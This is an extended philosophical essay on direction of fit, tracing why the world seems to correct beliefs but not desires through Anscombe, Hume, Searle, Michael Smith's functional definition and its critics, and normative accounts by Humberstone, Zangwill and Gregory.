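# Direction of fit: why the world corrects beliefs but not desires

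## What does "direction of fit" mean, and what is it asked to explain?

Philosophers of mind and language use "direction of fit" to describe whether a mental state or the world is meant to change when the two disagree. If someone believes that the kitchen window is shut when it is open, her belief is wrong and she ought to give it up. If she wants the window shut when it is open, she is under no such pressure to stop wanting it, and she can get up and shut the window. Belief has a *mind-to-world* direction of fit because it is meant to match the facts. Desire has a *world-to-mind* direction because the facts are meant to come to match it.

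Philosophers have used this difference to define belief and desire, to separate reasoning about what is so from reasoning about what to do, and to defend the Humean theory of motivation, the view that no belief moves anyone to act without a separate desire. These uses all rest on a simpler idea, that reality can show a belief, but not a desire, to be mistaken. Most people find this obvious, but it has proved hard to explain. In *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (2012), Kim Frost even called the whole idea of direction of fit hopeless.

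### The shopper and the detective

Discussions of direction of fit usually start with a story that the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe told in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose that both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. Both lists fail to match the purchase in the same way, yet the mistakes lie in different places. The detective's mistake is in his record, but when the shopping list doesn't match the purchases, Anscombe wrote, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance".

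She illustrated this by imagining that the shopper's wife points out that he has bought margarine when the list says butter. It would be absurd for him to agree that they must correct the mistake and then change the word on the list to "margarine", although the detective should make exactly that change to his own record. The detective's only mistake is that he has recorded a purchase that never took place, so rewriting the entry fully corrects it. Rewriting the shopping list would also make it match what is in the bag. But the list was meant to determine what the shopper bought, so changing it afterwards would not correct his mistake, and the couple would still have no butter.

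A match is therefore not enough for success, even for the detective, because it also matters which side someone adjusted to get it. If he crept into the kitchen and swapped the margarine for butter, his record would match the contents of the fridge but still be false about what the man bought. In Michael Thompson's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective fixes a mismatch by altering his list, and the shopper by altering the contents of his basket. The shopper's list contained no error, so if he decides that margarine will do and crosses out "butter", he has changed his mind rather than corrected a mistake.

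Anscombe added the condition that the disagreement between list and purchases, "and this alone", must constitute the mistake. A shopping list can be bad in other ways, which her claim does not cover. The man may have written down something that no shop in town stocks, or something that will make his family ill. Those are errors of judgement in drawing up the list, and they would be errors even if he bought every item on it.

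In Anscombe's own summary of the passage, the example leads to the question of whether there is "practical knowledge", the knowledge a person has of what he is doing on purpose, which does not come from watching himself do it. She was not building a theory of belief and desire. Frost argues that later readers misunderstood her, and they clearly departed from her text in one way. Anscombe compared a record with an intention and with an order, and her readers replaced these two with desire. This matters because an intention can be carried out wrongly, as when a man means to buy butter and comes home with margarine. When a man wants the rain to stop and it goes on raining, nobody has made a mistake, since there is no action to be mistaken. So the example gives good reason to think that a mismatch need not be the fault of the state of mind, but much less reason to think that when a desire goes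 unmet, the fault must lie with the world.

### Hume: a passion copies nothing

The idea that desires cannot be false is much older than the shopping list example. David Hume argued for it in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where "passion" covers both desires and emotions. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he wrote that something is contrary to truth or reason when an idea, taken as a copy, disagrees with the object it represents. He called a passion an "original existence", meaning that it is a fact in its own right and not a copy of some other fact. When he is angry, he wrote, he no more refers to any other object than when he is thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. Since a passion doesn't represent anything, he concluded, it cannot be contrary to truth or reason. He accepted the consequence that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction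 of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

The comparison with height is the weak point of the argument. Anger is usually directed at somebody and a desire for butter is about butter, whereas being five feet tall is not about anything. If a desire has a subject matter, it contains something the world can match or fail to match, and Hume's premise looks false.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, describe direction of fit as the most influential modern version of Hume's claim. It is attractive because it lets philosophers keep Hume's conclusion without his premise that desires represent nothing. On the modern view, a desire represents how things would be if the person got what she wanted, but in having the desire she does not take things to be that way already.

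### Austin, Searle and Platts

The phrase comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for something else. Austin (1953), in *How to Talk*, imagined a stripped-down language whose only sentences have the form "1227 is a rhombus", with a numeral for an item and a word for its type. Speakers of this language can still do different things by uttering the same sentence. A speaker who is handed a specimen and asked what it is starts with the item and finds a name for it, such as "daphnia", a kind of water flea. A speaker who is handed a slide and asked for the daphnia in it starts with the name and finds an item. Austin called this a difference in direction of fit and compared it to the difference between fitting a nut with a bolt and fitting a bolt with a nut.

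Both of these performances are assertions that a speaker can get wrong, and neither has anything to do with wanting. Austin also distinguished direction of fit from what he called the "onus of match", which concerns whether the type of the item or the sense of the word is in question when someone doubts the match. Later writers mostly draw only one distinction, and they use "direction of fit", Austin's term for the starting point, to mark where the fault lies.

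The American philosopher John Searle joined Austin's phrase to Anscombe's story in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), which classifies the things people do in speaking, such as asserting, ordering and promising. He listed twelve respects in which these acts differ and counted direction of fit among the three most important. Assertions and descriptions have the word-to-world direction, while requests, commands and promises have the world-to-word direction. In his retelling, the two men leave the supermarket with identical lists, so an observer could not tell from the paper which list was which. Searle concluded that an utterance has two components, which he wrote as F(p). The list supplies the content, p, and the force of the utterance, F, determines how that content is to relate to the world.

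Searle later applied the same scheme to the mind. According to a 1984 review of his book *Intentionality* (1983), the content of a mental state determines what would satisfy it, and the kind of state determines its direction of fit. In a passage that Frost quotes, Searle explained the direction in terms of responsibility. If a belief is wrong, the belief is at fault, and the believer can fix the problem by changing it. If a desire goes unfulfilled, the world is, "so to speak", at fault, and changing the desire does not fix the problem in that way. Much of this explanation depends on the phrase "so to speak", since rain is not at fault for falling on a picnic. Searle treated direction of fit as a basic notion that cannot be analyzed further, and he did not say what the phrase was qualifying.

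His labels can also mislead. A reader who takes "mind-to-world", the label for belief, to describe causation could think it means that the mind acts on the world, which is what happens with desire. For this reason, Frost prefers the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone's terms, *thetic* for the direction of belief and *telic* for that of desire. The more common labels are harmless as long as "mind-to-world" is taken to mean that the mind is supposed to fit the world.

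The summary that philosophers quote most often comes from Mark Platts's *Ways of Meaning* (1979). Platts wrote that beliefs aim at the true, and that falsity is "a decisive failing in a belief", or close to that, so people should discard false beliefs. Desires aim at realisation, and the fact that a desired thing has not come about is "not yet a failing in the desire". The world, "crudely", should change to fit the desire. Sobel and Copp point out that Platts did not endorse this view. Frost explains that Platts suspected all desires involve elements of belief, in which case no desire would have only the world-to-mind direction.

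Others have since built these slogans into a doctrine. *Refitting the Mirrors*, by Miracchi and Carter, sets out its usual commitments. The doctrine holds that there are exactly two directions, and that success for a state consists in fit in its own direction. It also holds that beliefs, by their nature, ought to fit the world, that the world ought to fit desires, and that each state on one side has a mirror image on the other. Timothy Williamson, for example, proposed in 2000 that desire stands to action as belief stands to knowledge. By 2017 he had replaced desire with intention, partly because practical reasoning should end in an intention and not in another desire. The same gap between intending and wanting appeared when Anscombe's readers moved from the shopping list to desires in general.

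### One content, two attitudes

Let p be the proposition that there is milk in the fridge. Tom, who bought a carton yesterday, believes that p. Maria, who has just finished the carton, wants p to be the case. What a state is about is its *content*, so Tom's belief and Maria's desire have the same content. To believe that p is, roughly, to take p to be true. To desire that p is, roughly, to favour p's being true and to be ready to help make it true. More exact definitions would prejudge the dispute. Since p is false, Tom's belief is mistaken, but Maria's desire is only unsatisfied. This difference has to come from their attitudes, because the content is the same, and direction of fit is a proposal about how those attitudes differ.

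Maria wants milk in the fridge because she wants a cup of tea with milk, and she wants the tea just because she likes it. Her desire for the tea is a *final* desire, a desire for something for its own sake. Her desires to have milk in the fridge and to walk to the corner shop are *instrumental*, desires for something as a means to an end. An instrumental desire depends on a belief that the means will lead to the end.

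Now a neighbour tells her that the shop is closed, and she stops wanting to walk there. Hume's account explains why a fact seems to have corrected her desire. Someone who wills an action only as a means becomes indifferent to it on learning that it will not work. Hume allowed that a passion can be unreasonable when it rests on the supposed existence of something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. But he insisted that even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable and not the passion.

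That seems right in Maria's case. The neighbour's news removed a belief about the shop, and she lost the desire to walk there because she had no other reason to go. She still wants her tea as much as before. The claim that the world corrects beliefs but not desires can therefore be true only of final desires. Hume's examples of desires that nature has planted in people include love of life, kindness to children and resentment.

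### Three ways for the world to correct a belief

"Correct" is also ambiguous, and much of the trouble in this subject comes from confusing its meanings. Suppose a hiker believes that a footbridge will hold her weight, but its planks are rotten.

Her belief is false, and its falsity is a failing in it. This is correction in the sense of *fault*, and it does not require anyone to discover the mistake. If she turns back because of the weather and never thinks of the bridge again, her belief was still mistaken. Platts's "failing" and Searle's talk of responsibility concern correction in this sense.

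Suppose instead that she looks down, sees the state of the planks, and stops believing that the bridge will hold. This is *revision*, a causal process in which noticing a mismatch tends to end the belief. The philosopher Michael Smith defined the two directions of fit causally, by what tends to happen to a belief and to a desire when a person has a perception to the contrary. Sobel and Copp observe that facts nobody has noticed do not reliably end any belief.

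Suppose instead that the hiker doesn't look, walks onto the bridge, and falls to her death. Nothing revised her belief that it would hold. But hikers who check bridges live longer than those who don't, and over many generations a species may come to consist of animals that judge such things well. Engineers do something similar when they scrap a machine that misjudges its surroundings and build a different one. This indirect correction is called *selection*.

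A false belief is at fault even if it is never revised or does its holder no harm. A man may hold a false belief about the number of sheep on a hillside in 1400 until he dies, and someone who wrongly thinks that every wild mushroom is deadly may live longer because of it. Revision also doesn't require fault, since someone may give up a true belief because of a forged letter.

The contrast with desire also changes from one sense to the next. It seems clearest for fault, because Maria's final desire for tea is not false and the empty fridge does not make it defective. For revision, the contrast is at best a matter of tendency, since people sometimes stop wanting what they find they cannot have. For selection, it is doubtful that there is any contrast. An animal with a strong taste for poisonous berries will die of that taste as surely as the hiker dies of her belief, even if the animal is not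 mistaken about what the berries are.

An account can therefore succeed for one sense and fail for another. Even if beliefs usually give way to contrary evidence, it does not follow that a stubborn belief is defective, just as the fact that most people are right-handed does not mean that left-handed people are doing something wrong. Nor does a rule that people ought to give up false beliefs show that they do. Sobel and Copp draw a related distinction between descriptive and normative readings of direction of fit, and they take Anscombe's to be normative.

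### Facts and what to want

The asymmetry matters more the more of ethics it covers, and Hume argued in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that it applies to all of morality. He defined reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood, and held that by itself it neither produces nor prevents any action. Since moral convictions do move people to act, he concluded that they cannot come from reason alone. At the end of the section, he remarked that writers on morals pass from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first.

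If no fact can show a final desire to be mistaken, a person could know everything about how the world is and still not have learned from it what to want. This is similar to the gap between "is" and "ought", but that gap is about logic: no "ought" statement follows from "is" statements alone. Someone can accept this and still hold that "people ought to keep their promises" expresses a true belief. Accepting the gap therefore leaves open whether facts can correct a desire.

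The same asymmetry appears in a recent argument about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, has claimed that failed predictions put pressure on a system to correct its false beliefs, but that there is no similar pressure to correct its bad goals.

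## Do beliefs give way to contrary evidence while desires persist, as Michael Smith says?

Yudkowsky's claim is about revision, and Michael Smith used the same sense of correction to define direction of fit. Smith first gave the definition in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and restated it in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). He wanted to replace the metaphor of states that "aim" at truth or at realisation with a plain description of how they behave.

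Smith's 1994 version, which he offered as rough and simplified, compares a belief that p with a desire that p in someone who has "a perception with the content that not p". The belief "tends to go out of existence", while the desire "tends to endure" and disposes the person to bring it about that p. Suppose Tom believes there is milk in the fridge and Maria wants there to be. When they open the door and see none, Tom immediately stops believing there is milk, but Maria still wants some there and gets ready to go out and buy it.

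Smith described this as a difference in *functional role*, meaning what normally produces or ends a state and what the state normally produces. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith takes the functional role of a desire to be a bundle of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. His definition doesn't contain the words "fault" or "ought". *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* (Law 2007) explains that Smith left such words out because he later wanted to use belief and desire to analyse judgements about what people ought to do, and the analysis would have been circular if his definitions of belief and desire already contained an "ought".

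### From the definition to the Humean theory

Smith needed the definition for an argument about motivation. By a *motivating reason* he meant the state of mind that explains why someone acted, whether or not it justified the action. *How moral knowledge motivates* (Proctor 2010) sets out the Humean claim that Smith defended. A person has a motivating reason to φ just when, for some ψ, she has a desire to ψ and a suitably related belief that she would ψ if she were to φ. Maria's motivating reason to walk to the shop consists of her desire to get milk and her belief that she would get it by walking there.

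Smith reached this claim in three steps:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has, among other things, a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.

It follows that anyone who has a motivating reason desires something. A motivating reason also requires a belief. Maria's desire for milk motivates her to walk to the shop rather than sit down only if she thinks the walk will get her the milk.

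The definition is meant to show why a belief could not play the role of a desire. A desire has to persist when a person learns that its goal has not been reached, because that is when she needs to act. If Maria's only state with the content "there is milk in the fridge" were a belief, it would vanish when she saw the empty shelf, and nothing would be left to motivate her to go to the shop. Smith went further and called it incoherent for a single state to have both directions of fit, though his critics dispute this.

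Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, denied that a belief can be a motive but allowed that a belief might rationally give rise to a desire. Suppose reason required people to want to help whenever they believed that someone wanted something and that they could help bring it about. A rational person who formed those beliefs would then acquire a desire to help. For Smith, the beliefs would explain the new desire without motivating it. Similarly, someone who infers q from p and "if p then q" has reasons for her conclusion, but it would be odd to call them her motives for believing it.

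The argument therefore requires a desire behind every action but leaves open where desires come from. It could be sound even if learning new facts regularly changed what people want for its own sake. To rule that out, a Humean needs a further claim, such as the philosopher Neil Sinhababu's claim that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is among its premises. Sinhababu also holds that desire is necessary for action, and he states both claims without mentioning direction of fit.

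Some critics reject the idea that motivating reasons are states of mind. They say that a woman who helps a neighbour is moved by the consideration that the neighbour needs help, and isn't thinking about her own desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) accepts that she attends to the neighbour's need when she deliberates. But he holds that this consideration moves her only because of a desire and a belief in the background, and that agents who never deliberate also act on desires and beliefs. He still thinks Hume was right about the nature of motivation.

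The step from motivating reasons to goals faces a different objection. Proctor, following the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, points out that someone who keeps a promise out of duty need not be trying to bring about any further state of affairs. So if a goal is a result to be produced, not every motivating reason involves one. Proctor accepts that every intentional action has a goal if that only means it is done for some purpose. But then the step is close to a truism, and Smith's other two steps have to show that having a purpose always amounts to having a desire. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply published in the same year as Smith's first paper, held that his arguments did not settle the issue in the Humeans' favour.

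### What counts as a perception?

Sobel and Copp explain why Smith needed the awkward phrase "a perception with the content that not p." In ordinary English, saying that a driver perceives that the road is wet implies that she believes it is wet. If Smith's definition used "perceives that" in this sense, it would be circular, because it would define beliefs as the states that tend to disappear when contrary beliefs arrive. Smith's phrase doesn't imply belief, since a road can look wet to someone who doesn't believe that it is.

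But on the weaker reading the definition seems to be false. On a hot day, a dry road often looks as if it has puddles on it. An experienced driver then has a perception with the content that the road ahead is wet, but according to Sobel and Copp she has no tendency to stop believing that it is dry. The appearance would change her mind only if she took it to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate is itself a belief. So Smith's definition is circular if the perception is or involves a belief, and if the perception is only an appearance, many beliefs don't behave as the definition says.

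Sobel and Copp looked for a middle case between the two. One candidate is seeing an event, which doesn't require the corresponding belief. Oedipus can see his mother come into the room without believing that his mother has come in, because he doesn't know who she is. For the same reason, what he sees need not disturb his belief that his mother is elsewhere. The perception has to present the fact that p is false in a form that can conflict with a belief that p, and seeing a person or an event doesn't always do that.

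They then considered a perception that counts as *evidence* that p is false. Such a perception would have some tendency to drive out the belief that p, but only if the person treated it as evidence. To treat something as evidence against p is to judge that it counts in favour of believing that p is false, and this judgement is itself a belief.

Their last proposal was that a state is a belief if some state of any kind with the opposite content tends to drive it out. This nearly works. A belief that it is raining drives out the belief that it is dry, but not the desire for dry weather. Even a desire for rain need not drive out that desire, since people often knowingly want incompatible things. But the test would wrongly count some intentions and desires as beliefs. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to end an intention to visit Paris, and settled contentment with never having seen Paris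 tends to end the desire to see it.

How much the circularity matters depends on what the definition is for. According to Sobel and Copp, Humberstone thought it no objection because, in his view, Smith was not trying to analyse the concept of belief. They reply that Smith explicitly set out to answer the question "What is a desire?" and that his account of directions of fit was part of the answer. They seem to be right about this. A test that requires identifying some of an unfamiliar animal's beliefs first would not help someone find out which of its inner states are beliefs. But a circular statement can still be true. If people can already tell beliefs from desires, the statement that beliefs give way to contrary beliefs, and desires do not, may describe a real difference between them.

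### Beliefs that stay and desires that go

Smith's definition also faces counterexamples that don't involve optical illusions. Sobel and Copp imagine Fred, who is sure that it will not rain and remains sure even as he watches enormous black clouds approach and agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole is sure that God exists, and she remains sure although she admits that the evil in the world makes it look otherwise. Sobel and Copp ask whether Smith must say that Fred and Nicole don't believe these things but only wish they were true.

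Smith need not count Fred's conviction as a desire. On his definition, a desire endures and also disposes its holder to do something about the mismatch, and Fred isn't trying to hold off the rain. But the conviction doesn't behave like a belief either, because it survives the sight of the clouds. The definition therefore leaves it unclassified, which is still a serious failure, since Fred's conviction is obviously a belief.

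Their next example is Jim, who is sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and would go on believing it however things appeared to him. It is hard even to say what a perception that 2 + 2 is not 4 would be. If Jim put two coins next to two others and counted five, he would conclude that he had miscounted or that someone had slipped in a coin. Smith could restrict the definition to beliefs about things that people can perceive, but then he would no longer be saying what all beliefs have in common.

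Law adds the case of someone in a high place who believes that he will fall even though he can see that the supports are solid. This case is less clear than the others, because he may be terrified of falling without believing that he will. Law's appeal to delusions is stronger. Psychologists and psychiatrists have documented many patients whose beliefs resist correction, and these states are usually called delusions because they are beliefs.

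Some desires also disappear when, under the definition, they should last. Sobel and Copp describe Sue, who supports the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, but only while they are winning. Seeing them start to lose is enough to end her desire for them to win. Sobel and Copp argue that while she supports the 49ers, she does want them to win, and doesn't just want to be on the winning side. Her desire to back a winner lasts through every change of team and explains why she took up the 49ers, but she can satisfy it only by actually wanting a particular team to win.

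Law's example is more troubling because it involves something people need. It is a case of *adaptive preferences*, the term philosophers and economists use for desires that change when people see that they won't be fulfilled. Law takes it from the economist Amartya Sen, via the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their own health as better than Indian men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier by outside assessment. He suggested that the women were content with relatively poor health because they knew care was harder for them to get. Law concludes that their desire for good health care had disappeared.

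The finding is evidence that the women had lowered their expectations, but it doesn't show that they had stopped wanting better health. They were rating their health, and a woman may call hers good because she compares it with what she has learned to expect, while still wanting a doctor when she is ill. Seeing that one lacks something is also different from seeing that one will never get it. Smith's definition is about someone who perceives that p is not the case, and Maria's desire for milk easily survives that, whereas adaptive preferences respond to the thought that p is out of reach. But if some of the women really had stopped wanting better health because they saw no prospect of it, that would count against any claim that facts don't change final desires, since people want health at least partly for its own sake.

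Hope is harder to place than any of these. *A State of Besire* (2021) uses the example of a man who has sold 20 copies of his self-published novel and hopes to win the Nobel Prize. He may keep hoping until the announcement, but once someone else has won, he will tend to find that he can't. In another example, Brown's boss tells him that he won't get a raise. Brown stops believing that a raise is coming, but until he sees his next pay he may hope that she will change her mind. Hope that p therefore survives strong evidence against p, as a desire does. But it tends to end when the evidence is conclusive, as a belief does, whereas a plain desire for the prize could last for years after the announcement.

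Smith had already considered the objection that hopes and wishes share desire's direction of fit without being desires. He replied that Humeans could widen their claim to cover all "pro-attitudes", Donald Davidson's term for states of being in favour of something. But on Smith's own definition the novelist's hope looks more like a belief, because it gives way once the result is known. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out another problem with the reply. If anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire or a pro-attitude, then every action will involve one, but only by definition.

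*A State of Besire* proposes a revised test in which a state is belief-like if it tends to give way to evidence that p is false, and desire-like if it tends to persist despite such evidence. Hope counts as both because it responds differently to different strengths of evidence. This test describes hope better, but it gives up the clean division Smith wanted. Most beliefs survive some weak evidence against them, so unless the test specifies how strong the evidence has to be, nearly every belief will count as slightly desire-like.

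### Tendencies and lotteries

Smith's best defence is that he only said beliefs *tend* to go out of existence when they meet contrary evidence, so Fred and Nicole might be exceptions consistent with his claim. Law replies that "tends to" can't just mean that most beliefs behave this way. If it did, something else would have to make the exceptional beliefs count as beliefs, and that would be the real definition. So every belief must have the tendency, even if it doesn't always show.

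Law compares beliefs to sugar. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it doesn't dissolve in water that is already saturated. Likewise, a belief might be disposed to give way to contrary perception even when something prevents it from doing so. Shafer-Landau doubts that a single belief can have a tendency at all. But a single lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and it isn't obvious why beliefs should be different.

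Law thinks the defence fails anyway, because of the Müller-Lyer illusion. He draws two lines of equal length on the board, checks them with a metre-stick, and then adds the arrowheads that make one look longer. He now has a perception that the lines differ in length, but he still believes they are equal, and he sees no reason to think this belief has any tendency to disappear.

This conclusion may be premature. If Law forgot that he had measured the lines and had never heard of the illusion, he would probably look at the board and conclude that the lines are unequal. That is some evidence that his belief was disposed to give way and that his knowledge prevented it from doing so, as the dissolved sugar keeps the lump from dissolving. The experienced driver's belief that the road is dry might likewise depend on what she knows about hot roads.

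This reply brings back the circularity. Someone who defends Smith this way has to say when a belief does give way, and the obvious answer is when the person trusts what she sees, which means believing that things are as they look. The defender also needs a principled test for interference. Otherwise he could put any awkward case down to interference, and the definition would no longer rule anything out. He could say, for example, that Sue's desire for a 49ers victory was disposed to last but that her dislike of losing interfered.

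Smith suggested another refinement, that a desire that p also shows itself in a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery with some chance of p as the prize. This could help with desires that people can do nothing about, since a man who has given up trying to get something might still pay for a small chance of it. Sobel and Copp reply that some things can't be won in a lottery. Sue wanted the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, so a win awarded by lottery would not have given her what she wanted. In other cases, people want something they believe nobody has the power to give.

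The reply works against literal lotteries. It works less well against the idea behind them, since Sue might pay to improve her team's chances, for example by helping to hire a better coach. But even that version of the test would not save Smith's account of how desires respond to perception, because Sue's desire ended when she saw her team losing, and her willingness to spend money on the team presumably ended with it.

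A later defence, *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010), concedes that Smith's own version is circular. It keeps the metaphor but explains it by how beliefs and desires should respond to the world, rather than how they do. The drawback is that followers of Kant, who reject the Humean theory, can accept this version too.

### Does one definition serve the whole argument?

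A Humean might give up Smith's definition and keep his argument. The argument only needs some difference between belief and desire that explains why goals involve desires. That difference might lie in the reasons that bear on each state, or in how each state figures in inferences. If so, the counterexamples refute one account of direction of fit but not the Humean theory. This is a fair point, but the new account would have to support every step of the argument, which even Smith's own account has difficulty doing.

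The phrase "a state that the world must fit" shows the difficulty, because the world can't have obligations and so "must" needs explaining. In *Reason and Desire*, Smith explained it by saying that a mismatch between a belief and the world is "ground for changing the belief", whereas a mismatch between a goal and the world is ground for changing the world. This passage is about what people have reason to do, but the definition in *The Moral Problem* is only about what tends to happen.

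Each version supports a different step. If "must fit" means that a mismatch gives someone reason to change the world, it is natural to say that a person with a goal is in a state that the world must fit. But an opponent can reply that believing one ought to help a stranger also gives one reason to change the world, so it isn't clear that only desires are such states. If "must fit" means that the state endures and disposes its holder to act, it is easy to call every such state a desire. But the contrast with belief then depends on a causal claim that the cases of Fred and the experienced driver seem to refute.

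Proctor similarly argues that belief's direction of fit makes sense only in terms of reasons to revise a belief, while the Humean argument explains desire's direction in terms of dispositions to act. He calls the combination "an unstable chimera". If he is right, belief and desire differ in two separate respects rather than being opposites on a single scale, and we can't infer anything about one respect from a fact about the other.

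On Smith's definition, a desire that p endures when its holder sees that p is not the case, and it disposes her to bring p about. Endurance alone doesn't distinguish desires from other states. Maria could stand in front of the empty fridge and imagine it full of milk, or suppose for the sake of argument that it was full, and she could keep doing either while seeing that it was empty. Her desire for milk differs from these states because it disposes her to go to the shop.

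The Humean argument relies mostly on this disposition to act. It requires only that the desire last long enough to guide the action. Sue's desire could motivate her to buy a ticket and cheer for an hour before the score ended it. So even if Smith is right that every action involves a desire, it doesn't follow that desires persist for long despite contrary evidence.

The claim that desires dispose people to act also faces counterexamples. Some people with severe depression report strongly wanting to do things they have no motivation to do. Humeans can answer that the motivation is still there but is too weak to notice, or that the illness prevents it from leading to action. This may be true of many patients. But if people can always be wrong about whether they are motivated, the theory cannot be tested against reports of desire without motivation.

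### What the definition gets right

A more modest claim about revision still holds. When someone comes to believe that p is false, her belief that p normally ends, while her desire that p normally doesn't end for that reason alone. Sobel and Copp accept both halves of this claim in their own argument. The claim can't define belief and desire, because it uses the idea of belief to say what beliefs do. But as a description of beliefs and desires that people can already recognise, it fits most of the cases that raised problems for Smith, because the driver never comes to believe that the road is wet, Fred never accepts that it will rain, and Jim never accepts that his counting has refuted arithmetic.

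The word "normally" is still needed. A person can hold two contradictory beliefs without considering them together, and some delusions may be like that. Some desires also give way. Sue stops wanting the 49ers to win once she believes they are losing, and people sometimes lose interest in what they believe they can't have. But the change usually has another cause, such as Sue's wish to back a winner or a growing contentment with going without. Believing that one lacks something is consistent with wanting it, and people often need that belief to act on the desire.

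This is far from a complete account of belief and desire. Sobel and Copp think that a successful functional account would have to combine many differences between the two states, including differences in how they figure in inference. *In a Fitter Direction* (Milliken 2008) argues that the direction-of-fit metaphor misses the complexity of what beliefs and desires do and that philosophers should abandon it. Smith himself now says that someone who desires something for its own sake is disposed to feel pleased when she imagines having it, and to act when she believes that she can bring it about.

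The surviving claim also gives the world a smaller part in correcting beliefs than Smith's definition did. A belief gives way to another belief, so black clouds don't change Fred's confidence until he accepts that they mean rain. Most people would say that he ought to accept this, but that means he is at fault if he doesn't, not that he will revise his belief.

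## Is the difference a matter of what ought to change?

Fred stays sure that it won't rain while black clouds gather overhead. He is a problem for Smith's causal definition because his belief shows no tendency to give way. He is less of a problem for a *normative* account of direction of fit, which defines belief by how it ought to behave. On this account, his conviction is a belief because he ought to change his mind, whereas nobody would say that he also ought to stop wanting a dry afternoon.

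The simplest normative account keeps Smith's definition but replaces "tends to" with "ought to", so that a belief ought to disappear when a perception contradicts it. Law rejects this version because of visual illusions like the Müller-Lyer, where someone who has measured the lines ought to keep believing they are equal. The rule has to be limited to perceptions the person has no independent reason to doubt. Law accepts it in that form, but he thinks it then amounts to the familiar advice to proportion one's beliefs to the evidence.

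The half of the definition that covers desires is harder to defend. Law doubts that a desire ought to endure just because it is unmet, since whether it should endure depends on what the desire is for. Frost has a similar worry about Platts's remark that the world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires. If a man wants to commit murder out of curiosity, there is no moral sense in which the world should change to suit him. A normative account therefore can't consist of one "ought" for beliefs and the reverse "ought" for desires.

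### An intention behind every belief

Lloyd Humberstone, in *Direction of Fit* (1992), looked for the source of the "ought" in the person's own mind. According to Frost, he approved of Anscombe's talk of mistakes but thought that she had left it mysterious where the standard came from. His answer was that a background intention accompanies every belief and every desire, and helps to make it the kind of state it is. Frost gives the two intentions in Humberstone's notation:

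- for a belief that p: Intend(¬B*p* / ¬*p*)
- for a desire that p: Intend(*p* / W*p*)

B stands for believing, W for wanting, ¬ for "not", and the stroke for "given that". Tom believes that there is milk in the fridge, and this is a belief partly because he intends not to believe it if there is no milk. Maria wants milk in the fridge, and she intends that there will be some, given that she wants it.

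In the shopping list example, buying margarine was a mistake because the shopper intended to buy butter. On Humberstone's account, a false belief is a mistake in much the same way, because the believer intended not to have one. Fred's conviction can count as a belief, however stubbornly he holds it, as long as he intends not to be wrong about the rain.

But people can want something without intending that it come about. A man giving up smoking may badly want a cigarette but have no intention of smoking one. Frost argues that such cases, in which someone is alienated from his own desire, make the second formula false. Humberstone conceded that "intend" was too strong a word but didn't supply a better one.

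Frost thinks circularity is a worse problem. An intention is itself a state that the world is supposed to fit, so Humberstone explains both directions of fit using a state that already has one of them. Someone who didn't understand what it means for the world to be supposed to fit a state of mind would not learn it from his formulas. Humberstone acknowledged this too.

Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone's definition faces a problem similar to the standard one for Smith's. Smith requires a tendency and Humberstone requires an intention, but it seems possible to have a belief without either. A dog can believe there is food in its bowl, but it seems unlikely to have intentions about its own beliefs. A widow who has resolved to think well of her husband, whether or not he deserved it, can still believe that he was honest. We can say that she ought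 to care whether this is true, but that "ought" doesn't come from her intentions.

### Reasons in place of intentions

Nick Zangwill left out the background intention and defined belief and desire by what makes them rational and what they make rational. On his 1998 definition, which Sobel and Copp quote, a state is a belief that p only if "the perceptual experience that p" would rationalize it (make it rational), and a desire that p only if it would by itself rationalize the intention to bring p about. Seeing milk in the fridge makes it rational for Tom to believe there is some, and wanting milk there makes it rational for Maria to intend to get some.

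These reasons can be outweighed. *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind* (Zangwill 2009) gives the example of a man who seems to see a dagger in front of him. Even if he knows he is hallucinating, he has some reason to believe that a dagger is there, although all things considered he shouldn't believe it. Similarly, the way Law's lines look gives some reason to think they are unequal, but the measurement gives a much better reason to think they are equal.

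Fred's case fits this view as well. The sight of the clouds gives him reason to believe that it will rain, however he responds to it. Zangwill insists that a person can be subject to a rational norm without obeying it or even being disposed to obey it. He can therefore accept whatever psychologists find out about human irrationality, whereas a definition of belief based on how people usually respond to evidence works only if they respond fairly well.

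The account also accommodates imagining, since seeing an empty fridge gives Maria no reason to stop imagining it full, and imagining it full gives her no reason to go shopping. It fits less well with beliefs that have little to do with the senses, such as Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4. For these, Zangwill would presumably have to give proofs and other evidence the same role as experience.

Gregory's own account also appeals to reasons. He argues that beliefs are states that people have reason to change in light of the world, while desires are states that give people reason to change the world. In *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, Paar quotes Gregory's definition of desire, on which a mental state is a desire that p if, when p is not the case, it gives its holder "a subjective reason" to make p the case. Paar hopes to use this definition to improve theories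 that explain what it is for something to be good by the attitudes it would be fitting to have towards it.

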